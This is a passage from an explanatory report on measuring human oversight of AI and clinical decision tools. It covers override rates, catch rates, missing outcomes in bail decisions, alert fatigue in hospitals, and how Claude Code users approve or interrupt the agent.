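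A person who keeps a right answer despite wrong advice has caught an error, so relative self-reliance is a catch rate restricted to errors that the person could have corrected from her own knowledge. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors. A reviewer's first answer is right in 55 of those cases, and she keeps it in 72% of the 55. If she never overrides advice that matches her own answer, she catches about 40 of the 100 errors. More training could raise the 55, while the 72% depends on how easily wrong advice sways her when she knows the answer. Her overall catch rate of 40% doesn't show whether missing knowledge or deference to wrong advice is the bigger problem.

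Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and analysed 199. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with these explanations and 29.6% without them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was about 70% in both groups. After participants saw the advice, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% in the group without explanations and rose from 53.9% to 56.3% in the group with them.

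The AI was 86% accurate in general, but each participant judged 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but the overall override ratio from such an experiment can't be assumed to hold in a workplace, where errors are rarer and people may stop looking for them.

The two rates should be kept separate because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples followed more good advice than those given only feature highlights (higher relative AI reliance), but also more bad advice than those given no explanation (lower relative self-reliance). The estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 24.6% for the drop in self-reliance.

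Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions do not include asking people for a first answer, and that people may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. An office that added this step to measure reliance would change the behaviour it wanted to measure.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the machine from whether they follow it on the right occasions. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction. People who decide better with the machine than they would alone, but worse than the machine itself, seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of these people's lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

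The *reliance level* is the probability that a person follows the machine when it disagrees with her own prior answer. Two ideal decision-makers serve as benchmarks for her results. Both see the same cases and the same two answers as she does. The first always makes the best possible choice between the answers. The second also chooses as well as possible, but has to follow the machine exactly as often as she did. The *reliance loss* is the gap between the two benchmarks, and it comes from following the machine too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is the gap between the second benchmark and the person's results, and it comes from following the machine in the wrong cases.

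Suppose the better of human and machine, working alone, would be right 80% of the time, the first ideal decision-maker 90%, the second 89%, and the real person 84%. Combining human and machine can then gain at most 10 points. Reliance loss is 1 point (90 minus 89), and discrimination loss is 5 (89 minus 84), so telling this person to trust the machine more or less could recover only one point. Reviewers A and B are in a similar position. Each overrides 100 outputs, which is the right number because exactly 100 are wrong, and they differ only in which outputs they override.

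Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. That experiment was therefore a poor test of how well people judge when to override.

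The method needs a lot of data: the person's prior answer, the correct answer, the information available in each case, and a value for each right or wrong decision. If every case is unique, as with written reviews, nobody can observe how often the machine is right in similar cases, so Guo and colleagues can only put upper and lower bounds on the ideal result.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, also count cases where the person and the machine agree from the start. When both are right, the advice counts as helpful if the person becomes more confident. When both are wrong, it counts as helpful if she keeps her answer but becomes less confident. The researchers add these cases to those where she rightly switches to the machine's answer, rightly keeps her own, or abandons a wrong answer that both gave, then divide by the total number of cases.

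They calculated this measure for four medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis. Final diagnoses matched the advice in 71% to 81% of cases, but appropriate reliance was only 28% to 52%. In the study of heart tracings, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 27% of the matches. A hospital that reported only how rarely its clinicians overrode the AI would count those cases as successful cooperation.

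The lowest score needs some caution, though, because the measure can make confident experts look worse than they are. The score comes from 12 radiologists who read knee scans and were already right 79% of the time without help, about as often as the AI. If a radiologist is right and already as confident as the scale allows, seeing that the AI agrees can't raise that confidence, so the radiologist gets no credit on this measure.

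| Measure | What someone has to record |
|---|---|
| Override ratio | the machine's output and the final decision |
| Catch rate and false override rate | the same, plus the right answer |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | the same, plus the person's answer before the advice |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | the same, plus the information available and the value of each outcome |
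| Appropriate reliance (Campagner and colleagues) | output, first and final answers and the right answer, plus confidence before and after |

Researchers haven't settled on one of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of them, finds little research on whether they are valid across different fields. An organisation that can establish the right answers can sensibly start with the catch rate and the false override rate, because they don't require changing how people work. The other measures are more useful for finding out why a catch rate is low.

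### When nobody can see the right answer

Every measure in the table except the override ratio requires knowing the right answer, and in some settings the decision itself prevents anyone from learning it. Suppose a risk assessment recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but the judge detains him. No one can then observe whether he would have fled or come to court as promised. Likewise, staff in Clark County detained 73 young people whose scores didn't call for it. The county knows how often its staff overrode the tool in this way, but it can't tell from the records of those cases how often they were right to do so.

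The gap can be large enough to allow any conclusion. Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants. Judges detain 200 and release 800, of whom 80 miss a court date or are arrested again.

| What the 200 would have done if released | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| All would have behaved | 0 of 80 (0%) | 200 of 920 (22%) |
| 10% would have failed, like those released | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
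| All would have failed | 200 of 280 (71%) | 0 of 720 (0%) |

In the first row the judges do worse than a lottery, in the second they do as well as one, and in the third they never make a false override. The records are consistent with all three rows. An analyst who fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people resemble released ones has assumed the second row, and will conclude that the judges have no skill, regardless of what they actually did.

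Outcomes are missing only for the stricter decisions, such as detaining a defendant or refusing a loan. If a judge releases a defendant whom the tool recommended detaining, people can see what happens next. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. A lenient override can therefore embarrass the person who made it, while nobody can see that a detention was needless. A court that graded its judges only on known outcomes would give them a reason to detain.

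One way around the problem is to check the machine against something other than the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, had an unusual chance to do this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Workers can consult hundreds of items of administrative data, which a tool introduced by the county condenses into one risk score. County guidelines strongly encourage workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

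For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the scores that correct inputs would have given. Unlike reviewer B, the workers were more likely to override a wrong score than a correct one, even when overriding required a supervisor's approval.

The workers still had the correct family history in the data systems they used. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, emphasises this access and adds that workers drew on their experience and outside information when they sent low-scoring cases for investigation. The result is therefore better evidence about errors that a worker can check against another source than about errors built into the model, which correct records wouldn't reveal. The corrected score is also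 only a better prediction, so it can show that a worker resisted a faulty score, but not whether the child was safe or in danger.

### What random assignment adds

If a court assigns cases to judges at random, judges see comparable defendants, so a lenient judge's results provide evidence about how people detained by a strict judge would have behaved if released. Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants before each of two judges. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 fail to appear or are arrested again. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 99 do. The lenient judge's 300 additional releases led to 39 additional failures, or 13%. So about 87% of the 300 additional people the strict judge detained would have appeared in court and not been arrested again.

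This comparison works only if the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge released. If the judges worry about different kinds of defendant, the 300 aren't a well-defined group. The two groups may also differ by chance, so real studies need many judges and cases. The comparison gives no direct evidence about the 100 people in each group whom even the lenient judge would have detained, so researchers have to extrapolate to them from the pattern among judges of differing leniency.

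Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) use this kind of variation in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to estimate how each judge's overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations compare with what the algorithm would have achieved. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The rest outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

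An average for that court would hide the difference between the two groups. Banning overrides would prevent the harm most judges do by overriding, but it would also lose what the best judges add, and the override ratio doesn't show which judges are in which group. The estimates are limited because they come from one setting and rely partly on extrapolation. They also score judges only on defendants' misconduct before trial, which leaves out other aims a judge may have, such as letting a defendant keep his job.

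Randomly assigning the *advice* answers a different question, which is whether people decide better with the machine than without it. Suppose a court shows the tool's recommendation to the judge in a random half of 2,000 cases:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 300 |
| Released | 700 | 700 |
| Released and failed | 140 | 119 |

An unknown number, *b*, of the 1,000 people in each group would have failed if released. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, *b* should be about the same in both. Without advice, the judge released 140 of these *b* people and detained the other *b* − 140. The remaining detentions, 300 − (*b* − 140) = 440 − *b*, were needless. Adding the 140 bad releases gives 580 − *b* mistakes in total. The same steps for the group with advice give 538 − *b*. Subtracting one total from the other cancels *b* and shows that the advice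 prevented about 42 mistakes. *b* would also cancel if the court counted a needless detention as twice as bad as a bad release, but the size of the difference would change.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) develop this approach in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and apply it to a randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Giving judges the assessment didn't make their decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judges with the assessment, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose findings seem to be the opposite, studied different courts, tools and decisions. They looked at the occasions when judges overrode an algorithm, whereas the Dane County study compared all of the judges' decisions with and without one. Together, the studies give good reason not to assume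 that a conclusion about overrides in one court applies in another.

Experiments with invented or already solved tasks avoid the missing-outcome problem because the researchers know the answers. Researchers can get some of this advantage in real work by seeding errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on several types of input. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single verdict and by 3.8 points when it came in parts. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

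The overall score therefore improved without any sign that people had become better at catching errors. Following the AI a little more often raises this kind of score when the AI is usually right. A company that wants human review to protect against the AI's mistakes should care more about the roughly 60% of wrong advice that people accepted in both conditions.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

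Better data can't settle every dispute about an override. Suppose a tool recommends detention whenever the estimated chance of failure is above 20%. A judge accepts the tool's estimate of 25% for a defendant but releases him because he would lose his home if detained. She and the tool's designers disagree about how much risk justifies detention. An arrest a month later wouldn't prove her wrong, since she knew that one in four such defendants would fail. Complete data on 1,000 similar releases, with 250 failures, would confirm the estimate without resolving the disagreement.

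Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in human oversight, so some overrides that count as mistakes in the two-by-two table are part of the overseer's job. For example, an official might set aside an accurate prediction because it relies on the applicant's neighbourhood. This is a false override when measured against what later happened, but the official objected to how the machine reached its answer, and the outcome has no bearing on that objection.

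The same difficulty arises with everyday advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance in terms of desirable and undesirable advice, which covers more cases than correct and incorrect, but someone still has to decide what is desirable. If the company that sells the system decides, a customer who rejects the system's advice for good reasons of her own may be counted as under-relying on it.

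A panel of experienced people can review a sample of decisions, as researchers often do for clinicians' responses to alerts. The sample should include cases where the human followed the machine as well as overrides, since overrides alone can't reveal machine errors that the human missed. It also makes sense to hide the machine's recommendation from the panel. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people looked less critically at an AI's reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, and panel members could do the same.

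The result should show where reviewers disagreed, which a majority vote would hide. If five reviewers examine 100 overrides, they might unanimously support 40, unanimously reject 15 and split over the other 45. Under majority voting, a three-to-two vote against an override would count as an error by the person who made it. With all three numbers, a manager can see that 15 overrides need attention and that the organisation's rules don't settle whether the 45 disputed ones were right.

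Consistency is a weaker test, but it doesn't require agreement on the right answer. If an office gives the same case file to ten officials and five override the recommendation, the applicant's result depends on who is on duty, which is a problem whichever five are right. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, because ten officials with the same prejudice would all decide the same way.

An organisation can also examine the conditions under which people decide. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and fitting intentions. An auditor can check some of this without judging whether any particular decision was right. An official who had 30 seconds per case and no access to the applicant's file lacked the knowledge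 to judge, so neither her overrides nor her approvals deserve much weight. An official who meets all the conditions can still make the wrong decision.

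## Does a high override rate point to distrust or to poor design?

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, reject 3% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of its plans for a whole task. A simpler explanation than distrust is that people have opinions about plans, but approve routine commands without reading them closely after many similar requests. If rejection rates measured distrust, users would have to distrust the agent 13 times as much when they read a plan as when they read a command.

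An override rate depends on what people think of the machine, what it shows them, and how it asks them to respond. Some high override rates involve neither distrust nor poor design.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See argued in 2004 that trust guides people's reliance on a machine but doesn't fully determine it. Self-confidence also matters, because operators tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A senior nurse and a trainee may trust a monitoring system equally, but the senior nurse will override it more often if she is more confident in her own judgement.

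Override rates can also change while trust stays the same. If an update doubles the number of mistaken alerts from a hospital's software, attentive clinicians will immediately override more alerts, perhaps before their opinion of the software changes.

Busy people tend to choose whatever takes the least effort, which depends on the interface. A doctor will dismiss more alerts if dismissing one takes a single click and changing the prescription takes six. If rejecting a recommendation requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, an official will accept more of them. Fear of blame can have a similar effect. An official who overrides a risk score has to defend her own decision if something goes wrong, whereas if she follows the score she can point to it, so she may follow a score she doesn't believe.

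Researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine, but their answers are a limited guide to what they will do. Even a correlation of 0.5 between trust scores and reliance would leave three-quarters of the variation in reliance unexplained. The correlation also depends on the setting. In an office where every override needs a supervisor's signature, hardly anyone overrides, so trusting and distrustful staff behave almost identically. Questionnaires also tend to ask about a system in general, while an override is a response to one output.

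Ratings can also change for unexpected reasons. In a study by Faas and colleagues, tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant got a new feature for sharing interesting ones with each other. They said it created a sense of community, but all but one rated the work's connection to other people the same as before or lower. The researchers suggest that the feature made tutors notice how little connection the task still offered. These ratings weren't about trust, but a trust score could fall in the same way if people learn what a better system would do, even if they keep using the old one exactly as before.

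### How users of a coding agent change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses behavioural data instead of questionnaires. It analyses millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude, including sessions in Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. If the user turns on full auto-approval, the agent keeps working unless she interrupts. A *turn* starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, has a question or the user interrupts it.

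| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Auto-approval and interruptions both rise with experience. Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval as a steady accumulation of trust and the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. In its explanation, new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who saw only the interruption rate might instead conclude that trust shrinks with experience.

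An interruption is weak evidence of how much a user trusts the system, because users interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, in 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. These last three groups, 19% of interruptions in total, don't imply that Claude did anything wrong.

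The override rate also depends on how often the agent asks questions. On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Each question gives the user a chance to prevent a mistake that might otherwise have led her to interrupt. If a later version asked fewer questions, users could interrupt more often even if they trusted it just as much.

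Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled. The obvious explanation is that Claude improved and needed less correction. However, the success rate covers only the hardest of four categories of task, while interventions are averaged per session, so the sessions with more success may not be the ones with fewer interventions. Staff may also have learned to write better instructions. The per-session averages can't be compared with the 9% for experienced users, which is a share of turns.

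Anthropic acknowledges several limits. The data come from one provider, and Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before releasing it. Claude itself classified the sessions and the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The user base also changed during the study, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

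### Are experienced users monitoring actively?

The rise from 5% to 9% could occur without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose all users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that sessions have the same number of turns in both modes:

| | Turns with approval | Turns with auto-approval | All turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer users | 80%, of which they interrupt 1% | 20%, of which they interrupt 21% | 5% |
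| Experienced users | 60%, of which they interrupt 1% | 40%, of which they interrupt 21% | 9% |

The 1% and 21% are invented to fit the published totals, so they show only that a change of mode could account for the whole rise. If it did, the rise would support Anthropic's view that users shift from approving to interrupting, but it would not be evidence for the company's further suggestion that experienced users have developed better instincts for when to intervene. Publishing the interruption rate separately for each mode would show how much of the rise the change of mode does not explain.

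Longer turns could have the same effect. If experienced users' turns lasted 80% longer, the same number of interruptions per minute would raise the rate per turn from 5% to 9%. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that the default setting steers new users towards approving each action, so some of the shift may reflect the product's design.

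The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions. Following the same individuals from their first session would show whether people change with experience or whether those who stay were different from the start.

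The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. A count of interruptions doesn't record who was watching, so neither this figure nor the 9% of turns they interrupt shows how attentive they were.

A better test uses a *seeded error*, an error deliberately placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. In a test Anthropic reported in August 2026, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%, 95% Wilson interval 11.6% to 15.8%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

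The drop from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people stop reading. Some of the drop may arise because testers who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers may also have been careless because they had no codebase of their own to protect, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the test while making an automated check the default in place of user approval. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a user who approves every action is overseeing the agent carefully.

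The test doesn't show whether experienced users monitor actively, because it covered the approval gate, not the stop button. Testing Anthropic's interpretation would require planting an error in sessions with auto-approval and recording how many users interrupt before the error does damage, and how quickly.

Auto-approval is doubtful evidence of trust for another reason. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. Some presumably trusted the agent, but others may have been tired of the requests, and logs don't show which. Anthropic also announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans would start without routine approval requests. Auto-approval rates after that date would therefore mostly reflect the new default.

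The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that users change how they intervene as they gain experience. It doesn't yet show that they are watching closely.

### The same override rate, opposite problems

Hospitals have studied overrides for much longer than AI companies have. Prescribing software warns a doctor if, for example, a patient is allergic to a drug or already takes another that reacts with it. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, pooled results for warnings about drug interactions and found an overall override rate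 of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

Override rates don't show whether doctors were right to override. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, panels of pharmacists, doctors and nurses judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides to be appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An average of such different results would be of little use to any one hospital.

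Overrides are more informative when divided by type of alert. A study by Nanji and colleagues, included in the 2020 review, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
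| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Allergy and kidney alerts had almost the same override rate but needed different remedies. Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy alerts, so the hospital should show fewer of them, perhaps by removing outdated allergies from patients' records. Doctors were usually wrong to dismiss kidney alerts. Showing fewer of those might lower the override rate, but it would also remove warnings that doctors should have followed.

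A hospital can't assume that its high override rate has the same cause as another hospital's. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that allergy alerts were among those that doctors at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia most often overrode inappropriately.

Judgements of whether an override was appropriate also need caution. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covered drug-interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as Nanji and colleagues, and found the same override rate of about 60%. Its reviewers judged 68% of a sample of overrides to be appropriate, compared with 12% in the other study. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, scoring 0.84 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reviewers in each study shared a set of criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that another team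 would have used the same criteria. Differences between the samples could also explain part of the gap.

The 68% is notable because the sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Even in this group, carelessness would be the wrong explanation for roughly two-thirds of the sampled overrides.

Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that tells hospital doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. It appears if a doctor opens the checklist by mistake before the pharmacist has finished her part. Another, meant to identify patients at risk of suicide, relies on old entries in the patient's list of problems, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. A very high override rate for a single alert is a good reason to look for such faults before retraining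 staff.

### Comparing clinicians

Large differences in override rates between groups of clinicians can look like differences in trust. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about ibuprofen and related painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly.

| Group | Alerts | Override rate |
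|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 75 | 4% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 52% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 57% |
| Patients with earlier use of these painkillers | 1,412 | 60% |
| All other patients | 949 | 4% |

The first three rows suggest that rheumatologists distrust genetic advice and emergency doctors follow it, but the last two suggest that the difference may come from patients' earlier drug use. Clinicians hardly ever overrode the alert for patients with no record of taking these painkillers, but usually did for patients who had taken them before. Rheumatologists treat long-term joint disease, so many of their patients have probably used such drugs for years. It would be fairer to compare specialties separately for patients with and without earlier use.

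Clinicians also seem to have considered the genetic result. They overrode 30% of alerts for patients who broke down the drugs most slowly and 39% for those with a milder reduction in breakdown. If they had dismissed alerts without reading them, the two rates should have been about the same, unless the groups differed in other ways.

If one clinician overrides far more often than colleagues with similar patients, distrust becomes a more plausible explanation. A hospital could test this by showing clinicians the same recommendation in two versions, one attributed to the software and one to a pharmacist. If that clinician follows the pharmacist's version more often, she is objecting to the source rather than the advice.

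### What people give as their reason

Many systems ask clinicians to choose a reason when they dismiss an alert. Poly and colleagues found that common reasons for overriding interaction alerts included "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended". A doctor who picks one of these intends to follow the advice, but the system still logs an override.

This can account for most of an override rate. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, or 59.6%:

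| Reason selected | Overrides | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 38% |
| Will review the chart | 188 | 25% |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 | 24% |
| Will order a different dose | 11 | 1% |
| Other | 81 | 11% |

In 89% of overrides, the doctor chose a reason that included a planned further step. Repeating a high reading before changing a patient's medication, for example, is often good practice. If the alert offered this as an accepted response, the override rate would fall sharply even if doctors behaved the same way. The classification of delays is equally debatable. In another 182 cases, doctors clicked "remind me next visit", which the study counts as deferral. Counting those as overrides would raise the rate to 74%.

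The doctors' written comments gave more specific reasons. Some left the decision to another physician, so the alert had probably reached the wrong person. Some said the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, which the software could take into account if someone had recorded it. Others complained that the alert disrupted their work, and some disagreed with the recommendation. Only the disagreement looks much like distrust, and it may be distrust of one rule rather than the whole system.

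The reasons doctors give for overrides are weak evidence on their own. Doctors in the two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common answers such as "will monitor" revealed little about fatigue. A doctor in a hurry may pick whichever option closes the window. Hospitals can check some of these answers against later records, for example by counting how many patients had their blood pressure measured again after a doctor promised to recheck it.

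### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* occurs when excessive or irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss warnings whether or not they matter. Software in the two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients, and doctors overrode 95% of all alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

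A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, however. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reviewed 382 alerts about 20 medications and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. An attentive doctor who overrode only the irrelevant alerts would have an override rate of about 93%. The researchers chose these medications because doctors often overrode the alerts about them, so the 7.3% doesn't apply to alerts in general.

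*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) looked for a standard measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to measure fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Much of the literature therefore discusses fatigue without a way to tell whether clinicians have it.

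Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. A clinician who has stopped reading alerts should dismiss all types at similar rates. If she dismisses one type much more than another, she is still distinguishing between them, and the problem is more likely to be her judgement or the design of particular alerts. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, override rates ranged from 24% to 85% depending on the type, which is hard to explain by fatigue alone. If the problem is that doctors underestimate drug interactions, stating the danger more clearly may help more than showing fewer alerts.

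For measuring fatigue over time, Ray and colleagues propose a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the proposal yet. It also has a weakness when most alerts are trivial, because dismissing a trivial alert counts as an appropriate response. Suppose a ward gets 200 alerts a month, of which 50 are important:

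| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Important alerts followed | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Trivial alerts dismissed | 135 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Appropriate responses | 90% | 84% |
| Override rate | 70% | 89% |

Clinicians now follow 40% of the important alerts, down from 90%, but the overall rate of appropriate responses has fallen by only 6 points. Calculating that rate separately for important alerts would make the decline obvious. The seeded test of Claude Code similarly measured responses only to dangerous commands, although it compared different people at different points in a session.

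The evidence that more alerts cause more fatigue is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode alerts more often than those who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and observed nurses at only one point in time. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time.

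### Changing the alerts

The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that clinicians rightly dismiss. A less drastic one is *tiering*, in which software interrupts the doctor only for the most dangerous problems and shows the rest as a note on the screen, or not at all. Hospitals have also required written reasons for overriding serious alerts and tried software that learns which alerts a prescriber tends to dismiss. According to the 2026 review that describes the British nurses, studies at single sites have shown that each approach is feasible, which is a much lower standard than showing that it reduces harm to patients.

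Software that hides the alerts a doctor usually dismisses could be dangerous. If it had learned from the doctors in the study by Nanji and colleagues, it would have hidden the kidney alerts they most needed to take seriously.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes the redesign of an alert system at a large academic medical centre. Doctors had been getting an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found that 92% were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and introduced more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance.

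Acceptance could have improved without any change in behaviour. Of the 48 alerts, about 4 were significant. Suppose doctors acted on 2 of those and dismissed the other 46 alerts, for an acceptance rate of 4%. After the redesign they get 12 alerts. If all 4 significant ones remain and doctors still act on 2, the acceptance rate rises to 17%, but patients are no safer. Fewer interruptions would still save the doctors time. To find out whether they also pay more attention, the hospital would have to count how many of the 4 significant alerts they act on.

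*Making Healthcare Safer IV* (2024), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, provides the strongest evidence on outcomes. It found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted medication alert systems were associated with fewer medication errors and less harm from drugs. "Improved or targeted" covers more than removing alerts, so the finding doesn't show which change helped. Among the 44 more recent studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five assessed clinical outcomes.

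Randomly assigning clinicians to two versions of an alert would separate the effect of the interface from their trust. Suppose a hospital shows the same 1,000 warnings in each version. One closes with a click, and the other requires a written reason:

| | One click | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 800 | 600 |
| Appropriate | 640 | 450 |
| Inappropriate | 160 | 150 |

Comparable clinicians got the same advice, so, apart from chance, the requirement to write a reason must explain the 200 fewer overrides. Of the overrides it prevented, 190 were appropriate and only 10 were inappropriate. A manager who saw only the override rate fall from 80% to 60% might have thought that doctors had come to trust the system.

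If random assignment isn't practical, a hospital can change the alert in one ward at a time and compare that ward with the others over the same months. When it removes an alert, it can keep the rule running without showing anything to doctors. It can then use the log to count how often patients came to harm in situations where the alert would have appeared.

### What a better interface couldn't fix

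The three-month study by Faas and colleagues gives an idea of how far a redesign can help people who oversee AI. After six weeks, the eight tutors described the work as repetitive and doubted that their comments on the assistant's behaviour had any effect. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
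- an inbox with responses to the tutors' comments
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments so far.

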